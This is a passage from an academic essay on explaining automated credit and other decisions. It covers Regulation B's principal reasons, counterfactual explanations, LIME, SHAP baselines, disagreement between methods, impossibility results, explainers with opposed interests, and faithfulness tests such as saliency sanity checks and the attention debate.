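American law requires lenders to select among their reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, they must give the applicant the principal reasons, not every reason, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) examine these notices in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs the use of credit reports, limits the list of key factors to four. Regulation B sets no fixed limit, but its official commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and lenders usually give no more than that. These duties come from the statutes and the regulation, so withdrawing guidance that only interprets them, such as the CFPB's 2023 circular,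 would not remove them.

Congress wanted the notices to educate people. A rejected applicant would learn, for example, that the problem was her short time at an address or a recent change of job. Yet the commentary lets a lender write just "length of residence", without saying whether it was too short or too long.

The law also never properly defines a principal reason. The commentary suggests two ways for a lender to find them in a points-based score. It can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Some invented numbers show that these can give different answers:

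| Factor | This applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 28 | 35 |
| Credit history | 10 | 24 | 22 |
| Length of employment | 15 | 17 | 16 |

The applicant's biggest shortfall is 14 points on credit history when she is compared with people who just passed, but 15 points on income when she is compared with everyone. With three factors, the lender could list them all. If a score has dozens, the choice of method can determine which ones the applicant hears about. Four reasons might account for very little of a score with thousands of terms, like the one for hospital readmission.

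Barocas and colleagues point out that both methods identify the factors on which the applicant was most deficient, which may not be the ones she could most easily fix. Neither method identifies what would have got her approved. Barocas and colleagues add that it isn't clear whether lenders use these methods.

### The assumptions behind reasons and counterfactuals

Counterfactual explanations seem better suited to an applicant who wants to try again, since they describe a change that would have led to approval. But they can hide the factor that counted most against her, because a method that selects the easiest change tends to omit facts that nobody can change. Barocas and colleagues warn that such a method might conceal that a decision depended largely on race and lead the applicant to believe that the outcome was under her control. This would be especially bad in credit, where the law that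 requires reasons is an anti-discrimination law.

They argue that both kinds of explanation rely on easily overlooked assumptions. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose a model uses income and length of employment, and the lender tells an applicant to raise her income. If she moves to a better-paid job, her length of employment drops to zero, and the lender may refuse her again. If she stays and waits for a raise, both features improve, so she may need a smaller raise than the lender said. The lender didn't warn her against reducing her length of employment, perhaps because it had been good enough before.

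Another assumption is that changes in different features can be compared neutrally. Finding the smallest change requires a rate for converting a year in a job into income, and this rate usually comes from the spread of the training data. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender for whom a year is worth $5,000 of income and another for whom it is worth $10,000. Suppose an applicant would qualify at either lender with $8,000 more income or one more year in her job. The first lender would advise her to wait, because the extra year counts as the smaller change, while the second would advise her to earn more. Neither rate reflects how hard these changes would be for her.

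The explanations also leave out the rest of the applicant's life. Staying in a job to qualify for a loan might be foolish if a new job offers better health insurance. The explanations assume, too, that the model won't change and that more time in a job always helps. Lenders retrain their models regularly, so the advice may be out of date by the time she has followed it. A model might also favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so she could stay too long. Finally, loans differ in their terms, and a borrower who wants a low interest rate learns little from an explanation of how to get an expensive loan.

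Some of these problems have remedies. A lender can constrain its model so that a higher income never counts against anyone. Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions, want the law to treat these explanations as promises, so that an applicant who makes the stated change gets the credit even if the model has since changed. The lender's ignorance of the applicant's circumstances is harder to fix, because collecting what it would need to give her suitable advice, such as details of her health, family and plans, would invade her privacy. Barocas and colleagues rely mostly on hypothetical cases and don't measure how often people come to harm. They call for research on what people do after receiving such explanations.

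### European rights and the ability to contest

European law also leaves room for selection. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice asked for a concise explanation but limited what the firm could withhold. A firm that says some of the information is a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see.

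Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act gives people a further right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask about the role the system played and about "the main elements of the decision taken". The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already give such a right. The data protection rules on automated decisions cover those made solely by automated means, so Article 86 probably matters most when a human official decides with a system's help. Like "principal reasons", the phrase "main elements" requires the explainer to select but gives no criteria for selecting.

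One purpose of these rights is to let people challenge decisions. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, calls a decision contestable when the person it affects can examine the reasoning, find a specific point of disagreement and mount a challenge on that basis. Selecting among reasons can hinder this even if every reason given is true of the model. Suppose the applicant's default is a clerical error and belongs to someone with the same name. If the lender mentions only her lack of income and collateral, she has no reason to check her record. If it mentions only the default, she can get the error corrected, but the refusal will stand because of her lack of income and collateral. She needs to know both reasons to contest the decision effectively, since each is sufficient for refusal.

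Leonelli goes further and argues that post-hoc explanations can't support a real challenge. Someone who disputes an explanation from LIME or SHAP, he says, is disputing an approximation of the model made by a different system. This is a fair objection to surrogate models, but it doesn't seem to hold for all post-hoc methods. A counterfactual explanation is a claim about the model itself, which anyone with access can test by changing the input and running the model again. And if an explanation leads an applicant to discover a default wrongly listed on her record, she can challenge the record without knowing how the model works.

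### Who chooses the question

A defender of these explanations could reply that selection is harmless as long as it fits the question, and Lewis, Peter Lipton and Miller all give this some support. Listing everything would often be worse. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, consider a credit explanation a failure if it cites all the available features when most had no effect on the decision. The defence works well for Miller's conversation about the spider, where the person chose each foil and could keep asking questions.

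A rejected applicant is in a weaker position, because the lender decides how to interpret her question about why it refused her. It may tell her where she fell furthest below the average, or which change counts as smallest under its method. Martens and colleagues point out that "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy", and an applicant could easily mistake the answer to one for the answer to the other. The lender also chooses which outcome the explanation tells her how to reach. As Barocas and colleagues note, it could explain how to qualify at the interest rate that earns it the most profit. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, similarly argue that designing an explanation is not ethically neutral, because somebody decides whose understanding matters.

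Miller acknowledges that the explainer and the listener may want different things. He even suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better, if it gets people to act in some positive way. That is very close to what Zachary Lipton warned against. It also shows why fit can't be the only test, since a less likely explanation may fit the explainer's goal perfectly.

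So the defence succeeds only if the person asking has some control over the question, or if someone sets it on her behalf. Regulation B partly sets the question by requiring lenders to give the actual reasons for a refusal. Barocas and colleagues propose that lenders should at least have to disclose how they generate explanations, and suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. They also consider tools that would let applicants try out changes for themselves. This would come closest to Miller's conversation, but it could reveal the model. The loan rule uses three yes-or-no facts, so anyone could reconstruct it completely with eight queries. Real models would take more, but lenders that worry about trade secrets, or about people gaming the system, are unlikely to allow unlimited queries. These worries don't justify every omission,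 though, because a lender can keep its model secret and still warn an applicant that clearing her default will not be enough.

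## How explanation methods produce their answers

A lender could use software to choose the reasons it gives for refusing an applicant. With LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used feature attribution methods, the numbers depend on settings that somebody picked, and other reasonable settings give different numbers for the same refusal. The software's choice would still look more objective than a clerk's, because it returns numbers and treats every applicant alike.

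### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain a single output of any model without looking inside it. It works in four steps:

1. Describe the case by parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make altered copies by removing parts at random, and record the model's output for each copy.
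3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a small linear surrogate model to these outputs, and present its coefficients as the explanation.

Formally, the explanation is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model and

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

L adds up the surrogate's squared errors over the altered copies z. D is the distance between a copy and the original case x, and σ sets how quickly the weight π falls as that distance grows. Ω penalizes complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues made Ω infinite for any surrogate with more than K words, so LIME's selectivity depends on a setting, K, that limits how many words the reader sees.

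The user of LIME therefore chooses the parts, the distance, σ, K and the number of copies. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge some of the consequences. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", for example, no list of patches can explain the label. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear surrogate, though LIME can measure and report how badly the surrogate fits. They think the weighting makes LIME fairly robust to the random sampling. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

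The loan rule shows what the weighting does on its own:

approve if (steady income OR collateral) AND no recent default

Three yes-or-no facts allow only eight different applicants, so a linear surrogate can use all of them and no sampling is necessary. The applicant has no income, no collateral and a recent default. If all eight count equally, the coefficient for income is the approval rate with income (two in four) minus the rate without it (one in four), which is 0.25. Other weightings give other coefficients:

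| How much the other applicants count | Steady income | Collateral | Recent default |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as she does | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| One ninth as much for each fact that differs from hers | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.19 |
| Equally if one fact differs, not at all if more do | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row is calculated correctly from the same rule for the same person. The zeros appear because no single change would get her the loan. The larger numbers are averages that include applicants quite unlike her. Someone who receives only one row, without the weighting, can't tell which of these two things it measures.

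LIME can still be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy. The explanation of one output listed words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer who sees such a list can check the data, so small changes in the coefficients under another setting hardly matter.

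### Shapley values

SHAP uses a formula from cooperative game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a shared cost among the players who incurred it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to the features of a model and proved that, within a broad class of attribution methods, only one solution has a certain set of desirable properties. For feature i, out of n features, the value is

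φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are "present". The formula gives the average change in the output when i is added, over all the orders in which the features can be added one at a time.

A model usually can't run with some of its inputs missing, so the method needs a rule for what "absent" means. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses the name Baseline Shapley for the version in which an absent feature takes its value from a comparison case, the baseline. In this version, v(S) is the model's output for a mixed case that has the applicant's values for the features in S and the baseline's values for the rest.

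Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and take as the baseline somebody with income, collateral and no default. The rule approves the baseline and refuses the applicant, so the attributions have to add up to −1. Replacing the baseline's facts with hers, one at a time, turns the approval into a refusal at some point in each of the six possible orders:

| Order of replacement | Replacement that causes the refusal |
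|---|---|
| Income, collateral, default | Collateral |
| Income, default, collateral | Default |
| Collateral, income, default | Income |
| Collateral, default, income | Default |
| Default, income, collateral | Default |
| Default, collateral, income | Default |

The default causes the refusal in four of the six orders, and income and collateral cause it in one each. The Shapley values are therefore −2/3 for the default and −1/6 each for income and collateral.

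Another baseline person has income but no collateral, and the rule approves them too. Replacing their collateral status with the applicant's changes nothing, because neither has any, so the refusal is attributed to income or default, whichever is replaced first. A third calculation uses no baseline person and instead changes the applicant's own values one at a time.

| Calculation | Income | Collateral | Default | Question it answers |
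|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with income and collateral | −1/6 | −1/6 | −2/3 | What share does each fact have in the gap between her and someone who has both? |
| Baseline with income only | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | What share does each fact have in the gap between her and someone who has income but no collateral? |
| One change at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 | Which single change would get her the loan? |

The default is four times as important as income in the first row and equally important in the second. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's measure of responsibility, which gave each fact one half, provides a fourth answer. The zero for collateral is the most likely to mislead. Collateral gets a zero only because the baseline has none either, but she could easily take this to mean that collateral is irrelevant. Once the default no longer counts, offering collateral would be enough to get her the loan.

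The choice of baseline matters just as much with real data. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tables of data rarely contain a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally shift the attributions. An all-black picture is an obvious candidate for images, but data about a borrower have no obvious equivalent.

Many users avoid choosing a single baseline by averaging over a dataset, but they must then choose how to average. One option is to define v(S) as the average output over past cases that share the applicant's values for the features in S. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can give credit to a feature the model never uses. In their example, the model's output is y², so x has no effect. For a rare case with x = 5 and y = 5, either value is enough to identify the case in the data, so x and y get equal attributions. They also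 found this problem in a linear model of diabetes, where seven of the ten features had a coefficient of zero but still received non-zero attributions. Baseline Shapley correctly gave them zero.

Someone also has to choose which output to explain. A credit model may produce a probability, the logarithm of the odds and a final yes or no. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that switching between these outputs can change the sign of an attribution and even which feature ranks highest. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness result is correct, but it applies only after someone has made all these choices.

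### How practitioners handle conflicting explanations

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, investigated how often explanation methods conflict and what people do about it. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used these methods. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees counted it as a disagreement if the methods listed different top features, ranked them differently, or gave a feature opposite signs. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. They didn't mind if only the numbers differed, since different methods use different scales.

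The researchers turned these criteria into six measures of agreement and applied them to six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes as each feature changes slightly. The models were trained on data about criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, which had only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced negatively correlated rankings, so that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Agreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the 11 top words in the same position.

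For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two of the gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 when the researchers compared them pixel by pixel. The amount of disagreement depends a lot on what counts as a feature.

Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations for the defendants to 25 people from universities and companies. Participants judged that 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked the pairs to cover various levels of agreement, so this figure isn't a general rate. When participants explained their choice of method, 33% of the reasons concerned its theory or publication date, 32% were that one explanation matched intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit data in tables. They chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and one of the gradient methods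 in only 7%.

Fourteen of the participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. (The paper's widely quoted figure of 86% refers to the first 12 of these 14 people, so it is a very rough estimate.)

A disagreement between methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong, since the three results for the loan applicant disagree and are all correct. But hardly any of the reasons people gave for choosing a method were about which question they wanted to answer. Choosing by intuition is particularly risky because it makes people less likely to accept findings that are surprising but true, such as the asthma rule.

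*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. Practitioners would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but they still wouldn't know whether the explanation the methods agree on answers their question.

### What attributions can't settle

Imagine another lender, which uses this rule instead:

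approve if no recent default OR (steady income AND collateral)

This lender also refuses the applicant. With the baseline who has income, collateral and no default, her Shapley values are again −1/6, −1/6 and −2/3. But if she waits until her default no longer counts, this lender will approve her and the original one will refuse her again. Nobody could tell from the three values which lender she is dealing with.

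Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the same thing happens with large models under four conditions. The attribution method has to be *complete*, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline. It also has to be *linear*, meaning that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have on its own. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the case. The class of possible models has to be flexible enough for outputs to vary freely away from the case, as neural networks are. The baseline also has to include values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, which it nearly always does.

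Suppose that a user wants to know whether a little more income would raise or lower a model's output. She looks at the attribution and decides by any rule she likes. Her *specificity* is the chance that she keeps a starting hypothesis, say "raises", when it is true, and her *sensitivity* is the chance that she rejects it when the alternative is true, both taken for the least favourable models. The theorem is that

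specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A fair coin toss does just as well. The proof is by construction. For any behaviour near the case and any attribution, there is a model that has both, because changing how the model behaves further from the case can produce the desired attribution without affecting its behaviour nearby. So a positive attribution doesn't imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a zero doesn't imply that the feature makes no difference. People do draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measure of patient survival.

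The theorem concerns the least favourable models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained ones. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some tabular tasks, though not reliably, and no method did much better than guessing on images.

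Attributions do still reveal the behaviour of a linear model, and a gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. For anything else, a user with access to the model can test it directly by changing the input and running it, many times if necessary. In one example from Bilodeau and colleagues, about 20,000 runs are enough to find out whether a fairly smooth model responds to any of ten pixels, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. In the loan applicant's case, one run with the default removed is enough to tell the two lenders apart. Like Lipton, Bilodeau and colleagues want people to define their task precisely before they choose a method.

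Suppose a loan applicant starts with a set of models that the lender might be using, and the model's output rules some of them out. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation informative if it then rules out some further pattern of predictions on other cases.

By this definition the applicant's Shapley values are quite informative. Of the 128 rules that turn three yes-or-no facts into a decision and refuse her, only six produce −1/6, −1/6 and −2/3 with that baseline. If she also assumes that having income or collateral, or being free of a default, never counts against anyone, only the rules of the two lenders above are left. She has learned a great deal, but she still can't tell whether waiting would help.

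Explanations are much less informative when the set of possible models is larger. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is a decision tree of any depth. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, and so are counterfactual explanations that give a case with a different result without guaranteeing that it is the nearest one. This is because a sufficiently complicated model can match the explanation in a tiny region and do anything elsewhere. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, as long as their number is finite.

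The same methods become informative once the recipient knows the model is simple enough, for example that the tree has limited depth. A counterfactual explanation is informative even for complicated models if it is the nearest one, because every closer case then gets the original result. The search procedures used in practice don't guarantee finding the nearest one.

These results apply as much to an honest lender with perfect software as to a dishonest one. They set a high standard, though, because an explanation counts as informative only if it rules out some predictions with certainty. Trained models aren't arbitrary, so a developer may reasonably treat an explanation as a hint. Günther and colleagues accept this for data exploration and debugging, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. A wrong hint could do more harm to a rejected applicant, who might spend a year following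 it.

### When the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) base a legal argument on this kind of freedom. They distinguish cooperative contexts, where everyone wants the same thing, from adversarial ones. A team debugging its own model wants the most revealing explanation it can get, but a bank that has refused a loan has reason to prefer one the customer can't use against it. Legal rights to an explanation matter mostly in disputes like the bank's, while research papers on explanation methods mostly assume cooperation.

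The bank has room to choose in several places:

- **The method and its settings.** Four methods gave markedly different attributions for the same person and the same model of income. With counterfactual explanations, the researchers found over 100 for every individual in a set of German credit data with 20 features.
- **The model.** On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even where the predictions were the same.
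- **The reference data.** In a small constructed example with two groups of people, comparing a person with her own group instead of with everybody moved almost the whole attribution from one feature to another.

The bank can choose whichever defensible explanation suits it, without lying or tampering with anything. Since no standard makes one of them the correct one, the customer has no grounds for objecting. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations can't achieve the law's aims in such disputes. They may even do harm, by giving people the false impression that a decision was objective.

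Outright deception is possible too. Researchers have shown that explanations can hide a model's reliance on protected traits such as race or sex.

Bordt and colleagues think that explanations would be pointless if an outside examiner were checking the bank. Even to check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, the examiner has to be able to run the model on cases she chooses. With that access she can test the model for discrimination directly, and she would be wise to ignore explanations that the bank designed.

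Bordt and colleagues' claim that a "true internal reason" generally doesn't exist for a complicated model seems too strong. There is no unique way to divide a refusal under the loan rule into shares, but the refusal has two sufficient reasons that don't depend on the choice of baseline. A larger model may have too many sufficient reasons to list, but the claim that the applicant's default was enough for a refusal is still definitely true or false. A law that required claims of this kind would leave the bank less room to choose its explanation than one that accepted any list of important features.

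Babic and Cohen make a related charge in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), calling post-hoc methods "insincere-by-design". Nicholson Price explains the reasoning in a 2025 review of their article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. People want post-hoc explanations because the model is too complicated to understand, but the explanation has to be simple enough to understand. It can therefore give only a possible reason for the system's output, which may not be the actual one.

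Babic and Cohen see three consequences. Someone who has been denied parole can't rely on such a reason to improve her chances next time. People who compare their explanations may find that they seem to describe different rules, and lose trust in the whole system. And nobody can use the explanations to judge whether the real rule is racist or otherwise unacceptable. In a related paper, Savulescu, Babic and Cohen distinguish motivating reasons, which actually move an agent to act, from normative reasons, which would justify the action. They argue that post-hoc methods are presented as giving motivating reasons but give normative ones at most.

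Like Leonelli's objection, the charge fits surrogate methods such as LIME better than methods that query the original model, such as Baseline Shapley. The −2/3 for the applicant's default is an exact fact about the rule, not a guess about what the rule might be, though it doesn't answer her question. An explanation can also be simple and still true, as "your default was enough for a refusal" shows. A calculation has no beliefs, so it can't be sincere or insincere, but a lender can be insincere if it selects one of several answers and presents it as *the* reason.

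Where understanding is essential, Babic and Cohen prefer models that people can follow, though they admit these may be less accurate. They want lawmakers to face that trade-off openly.

### Fixing the question and the baseline

The explainer has most of these freedoms only because nobody has taken them away. A regulator could prescribe the method, the output and the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that once the model, the case and the baseline are fixed, only the Baseline Shapley attributions have the properties they list. American credit law already meets part of this requirement, since a regulator would only have to choose one of the two comparison groups that Barocas and colleagues discuss. The lender could then no longer avoid mentioning collateral by switching to a baseline without it. Anyone with access to the model could repeat the calculation and catch a false report.

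Bordt and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They answer that even with the method fixed, the lender still chooses the model, and an examiner would find it hard to argue that one accurate model is less appropriate than another. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that this problem has no general solution, because when features are strongly correlated, no complete ranking of them can be both faithful and stable. Equally good models may rely on different members of a correlated pair, so a faithful ranking has to change from one model to the next.

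This objection is only partly convincing. A faithful explanation should change when a lender replaces its model, and that is fine for an applicant who wants to know why this lender refused her. But if she wants to know what is wrong with her finances, the answer may depend on which of several equally good models the lender happened to keep.

A more basic limitation of a fixed baseline is that the two lenders above would report identical Shapley values under it, even though one of them would still refuse her after she waited. The regulator also needs to specify the right question for explanations to answer. If the purpose is to help people get approved, the lender should have to state a set of changes that would be enough for approval, such as clearing the default and finding a steady job. An examiner can check that statement by running the model once. With over 100 such statements available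 for a single person, the regulator would also need a rule for choosing among them.

Bordt and colleagues advise ignoring the explanations and testing the model, which is good advice for an examiner looking for discrimination across thousands of decisions. The applicant is concerned with one decision and can't run the model, so she still depends on the letter.

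## Plausible explanations and faithful ones

An applicant who depends on the lender's letter can tell whether it sounds right, but not whether it matches the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often confuse these two properties. They call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people.

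The phrase "reasoning process" can mean the steps a program took or the way its decision depends on the facts. Suppose two lenders apply the loan rule with different programs. The first program checks for a recent default and, if it finds one, refuses without checking anything else. The second checks income and collateral first, and refuses at once if it finds neither. The programs always reach the same decision, but the first refuses our applicant without checking her income, and the second without checking for a default. If a faithful explanation has to match the program's steps, the two refusals need different explanations. If it only has to match how the decision depends on the facts, one explanation works for both. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, use the second sense, as do most tests in practice,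 because a model's behaviour is much easier to observe than its steps.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness depend on three assumptions, which they list without endorsing:

- **Model assumption:** two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning.
- **Prediction assumption:** a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
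- **Linearity assumption:** some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

The loan rule violates all three assumptions. The two programs above make the same predictions by different steps. An applicant with income and a default is refused only for the default, but our applicant, who differs in one fact, has a second sufficient reason for refusal. The effect of collateral on the decision also depends on whether the applicant has income. A test built on one of these assumptions can therefore reject a perfectly faithful explanation.

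### Why approval is the wrong test

Jacovi and Goldberg advise researchers not to judge faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so people's ratings measure plausibility. Their argument goes a little too far, since someone who doesn't understand a model can still check a specific claim by changing the input and running it. But she is then relying on the result of the run, not on whether the explanation seems plausible to her.

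The same advice applies to comparisons with an answer key written by people, because such a key records what the model *should* have used. In medical imaging, for example, Akter et al. (2026) point out in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* that better overlap between a heat map and a tumour doesn't establish that the classifier relies more on the tumour, even though the heat map looks better.

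Jacovi and Goldberg also reject users' performance as a test of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and would make better decisions, but the highlights would not show which words the model used. The example suggests that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Such an explanation would be much less useful to a judge who wanted to know whether a prediction of reoffending had a lawful basis, and Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind she could get.

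An explanation that is faithful but implausible also causes problems. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* mentions a hiring system that rejected applicants for a clerk's job if they did not mention floor-buffing, a way of cleaning floors. Suppose a rejected applicant is told, faithfully, that her CV did not mention floor-buffing. She would probably assume that the explanation software was broken, and the employer might too. They would have some reason to think so, since broken software also produces nonsense. They could check by adding "floor-buffing" to the CV and running the system again.

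Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. They argue that an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it is bound to deviate from the model's reasoning on some inputs, and critics will always find a counterexample. This is convincing for a surrogate model that has to stand in for the original everywhere, but less so for a single statement such as "your default was enough for a refusal", which leaves a lot out but is entirely true. Still, degrees of faithfulness are more useful for most methods. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for one region of inputs but not another, and users need to know which.

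### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a test that doesn't depend on whether people find an explanation convincing. If a heat map depends on what a model has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. They took Inception v3, an image classifier, and replaced its trained weights with random numbers, working back from the output end until no trained layer was left. At each stage they computed new maps for the same pictures. In a second test, they trained smaller networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the wrong labels but could only guess on new images.

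Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at a late layer of the network. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes its pictures more attractive. It failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backprop with GradCAM, failed for the same reason.

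The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the ranking of pixels by size of attribution was still similar. But the signs of the attributions, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, were scrambled almost immediately, and someone looking at the picture could easily have missed this.

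Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no model, yet its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. One reason is that an object's outline is made of edges, so a person who expects a classifier to use the bird in a photo will be satisfied with a drawing of the bird. Another reason is the structure of the networks. The simplest image network slides one small filter across the picture and adds up the positive responses. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the filter positions around it give a positive response. That pattern is the same throughout a patch of plain sky, so the gradient is too, but both change at an edge. The edges therefore show up even if the filter is random.

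Later critics accepted that an explanation should depend on the model, but disputed some of the verdicts. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) blamed the choice of images. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a map of a trained network should highlight it, and a map of a random network may well do the same. Similar maps are therefore not evidence against the method. Yona and Greenfeld built new tasks with known right answers. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label the pair by the espresso. Guided Backprop now highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for untrained ones, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient.

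Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that noise improves a method's score on the test. A method that produced random static would get an excellent score, because two maps of pure static are completely dissimilar. They also showed that randomising the upper layers leaves much of a network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. When they covered up parts of images instead, Guided Backprop predicted the effect on the output much better than the plain gradient did, reversing the original ranking.

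The point about upper layers doesn't explain why Guided Backprop's maps changed little even when *every* layer was randomised, but Yona and Greenfeld's point about the pictures might. The test can still raise suspicion about a method, but it can't rank methods or certify one, though researchers sometimes use it to do so. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed a lot under randomisation and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", although maps of random noise would have changed a lot too.

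### The attention dispute

Explanations taken from inside a model are not necessarily faithful. Attention weights are the best-known explanation of this kind. An attention component gives each position in a text a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted average. Researchers often coloured the words by their weights and presented the result as the model's reasons.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. Neither was generally true. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged only 0.37 (1 would be perfect agreement). In one scathing review, the network put most of its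 weight on "waste", in "what a waste of time". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that favoured "was" and produced the same output, a positivity score of 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. They concluded that a heat map highlighting "waste" is misleading, because "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They replied that attention provides *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, so a second one doesn't make the first false. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for new weights separately for each text, and so had not shown that any trained model would produce those weights.

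They proposed four tests of their own:

1. They fixed all the weights to be equal. On two sets of news articles the network did almost as well as before, so attention had little to explain there.
2. They retrained the network from different random starting points, to see how much attention varies anyway. On one medical dataset it varied a great deal for patients without the diagnosis, which made the alternative weights look less remarkable.
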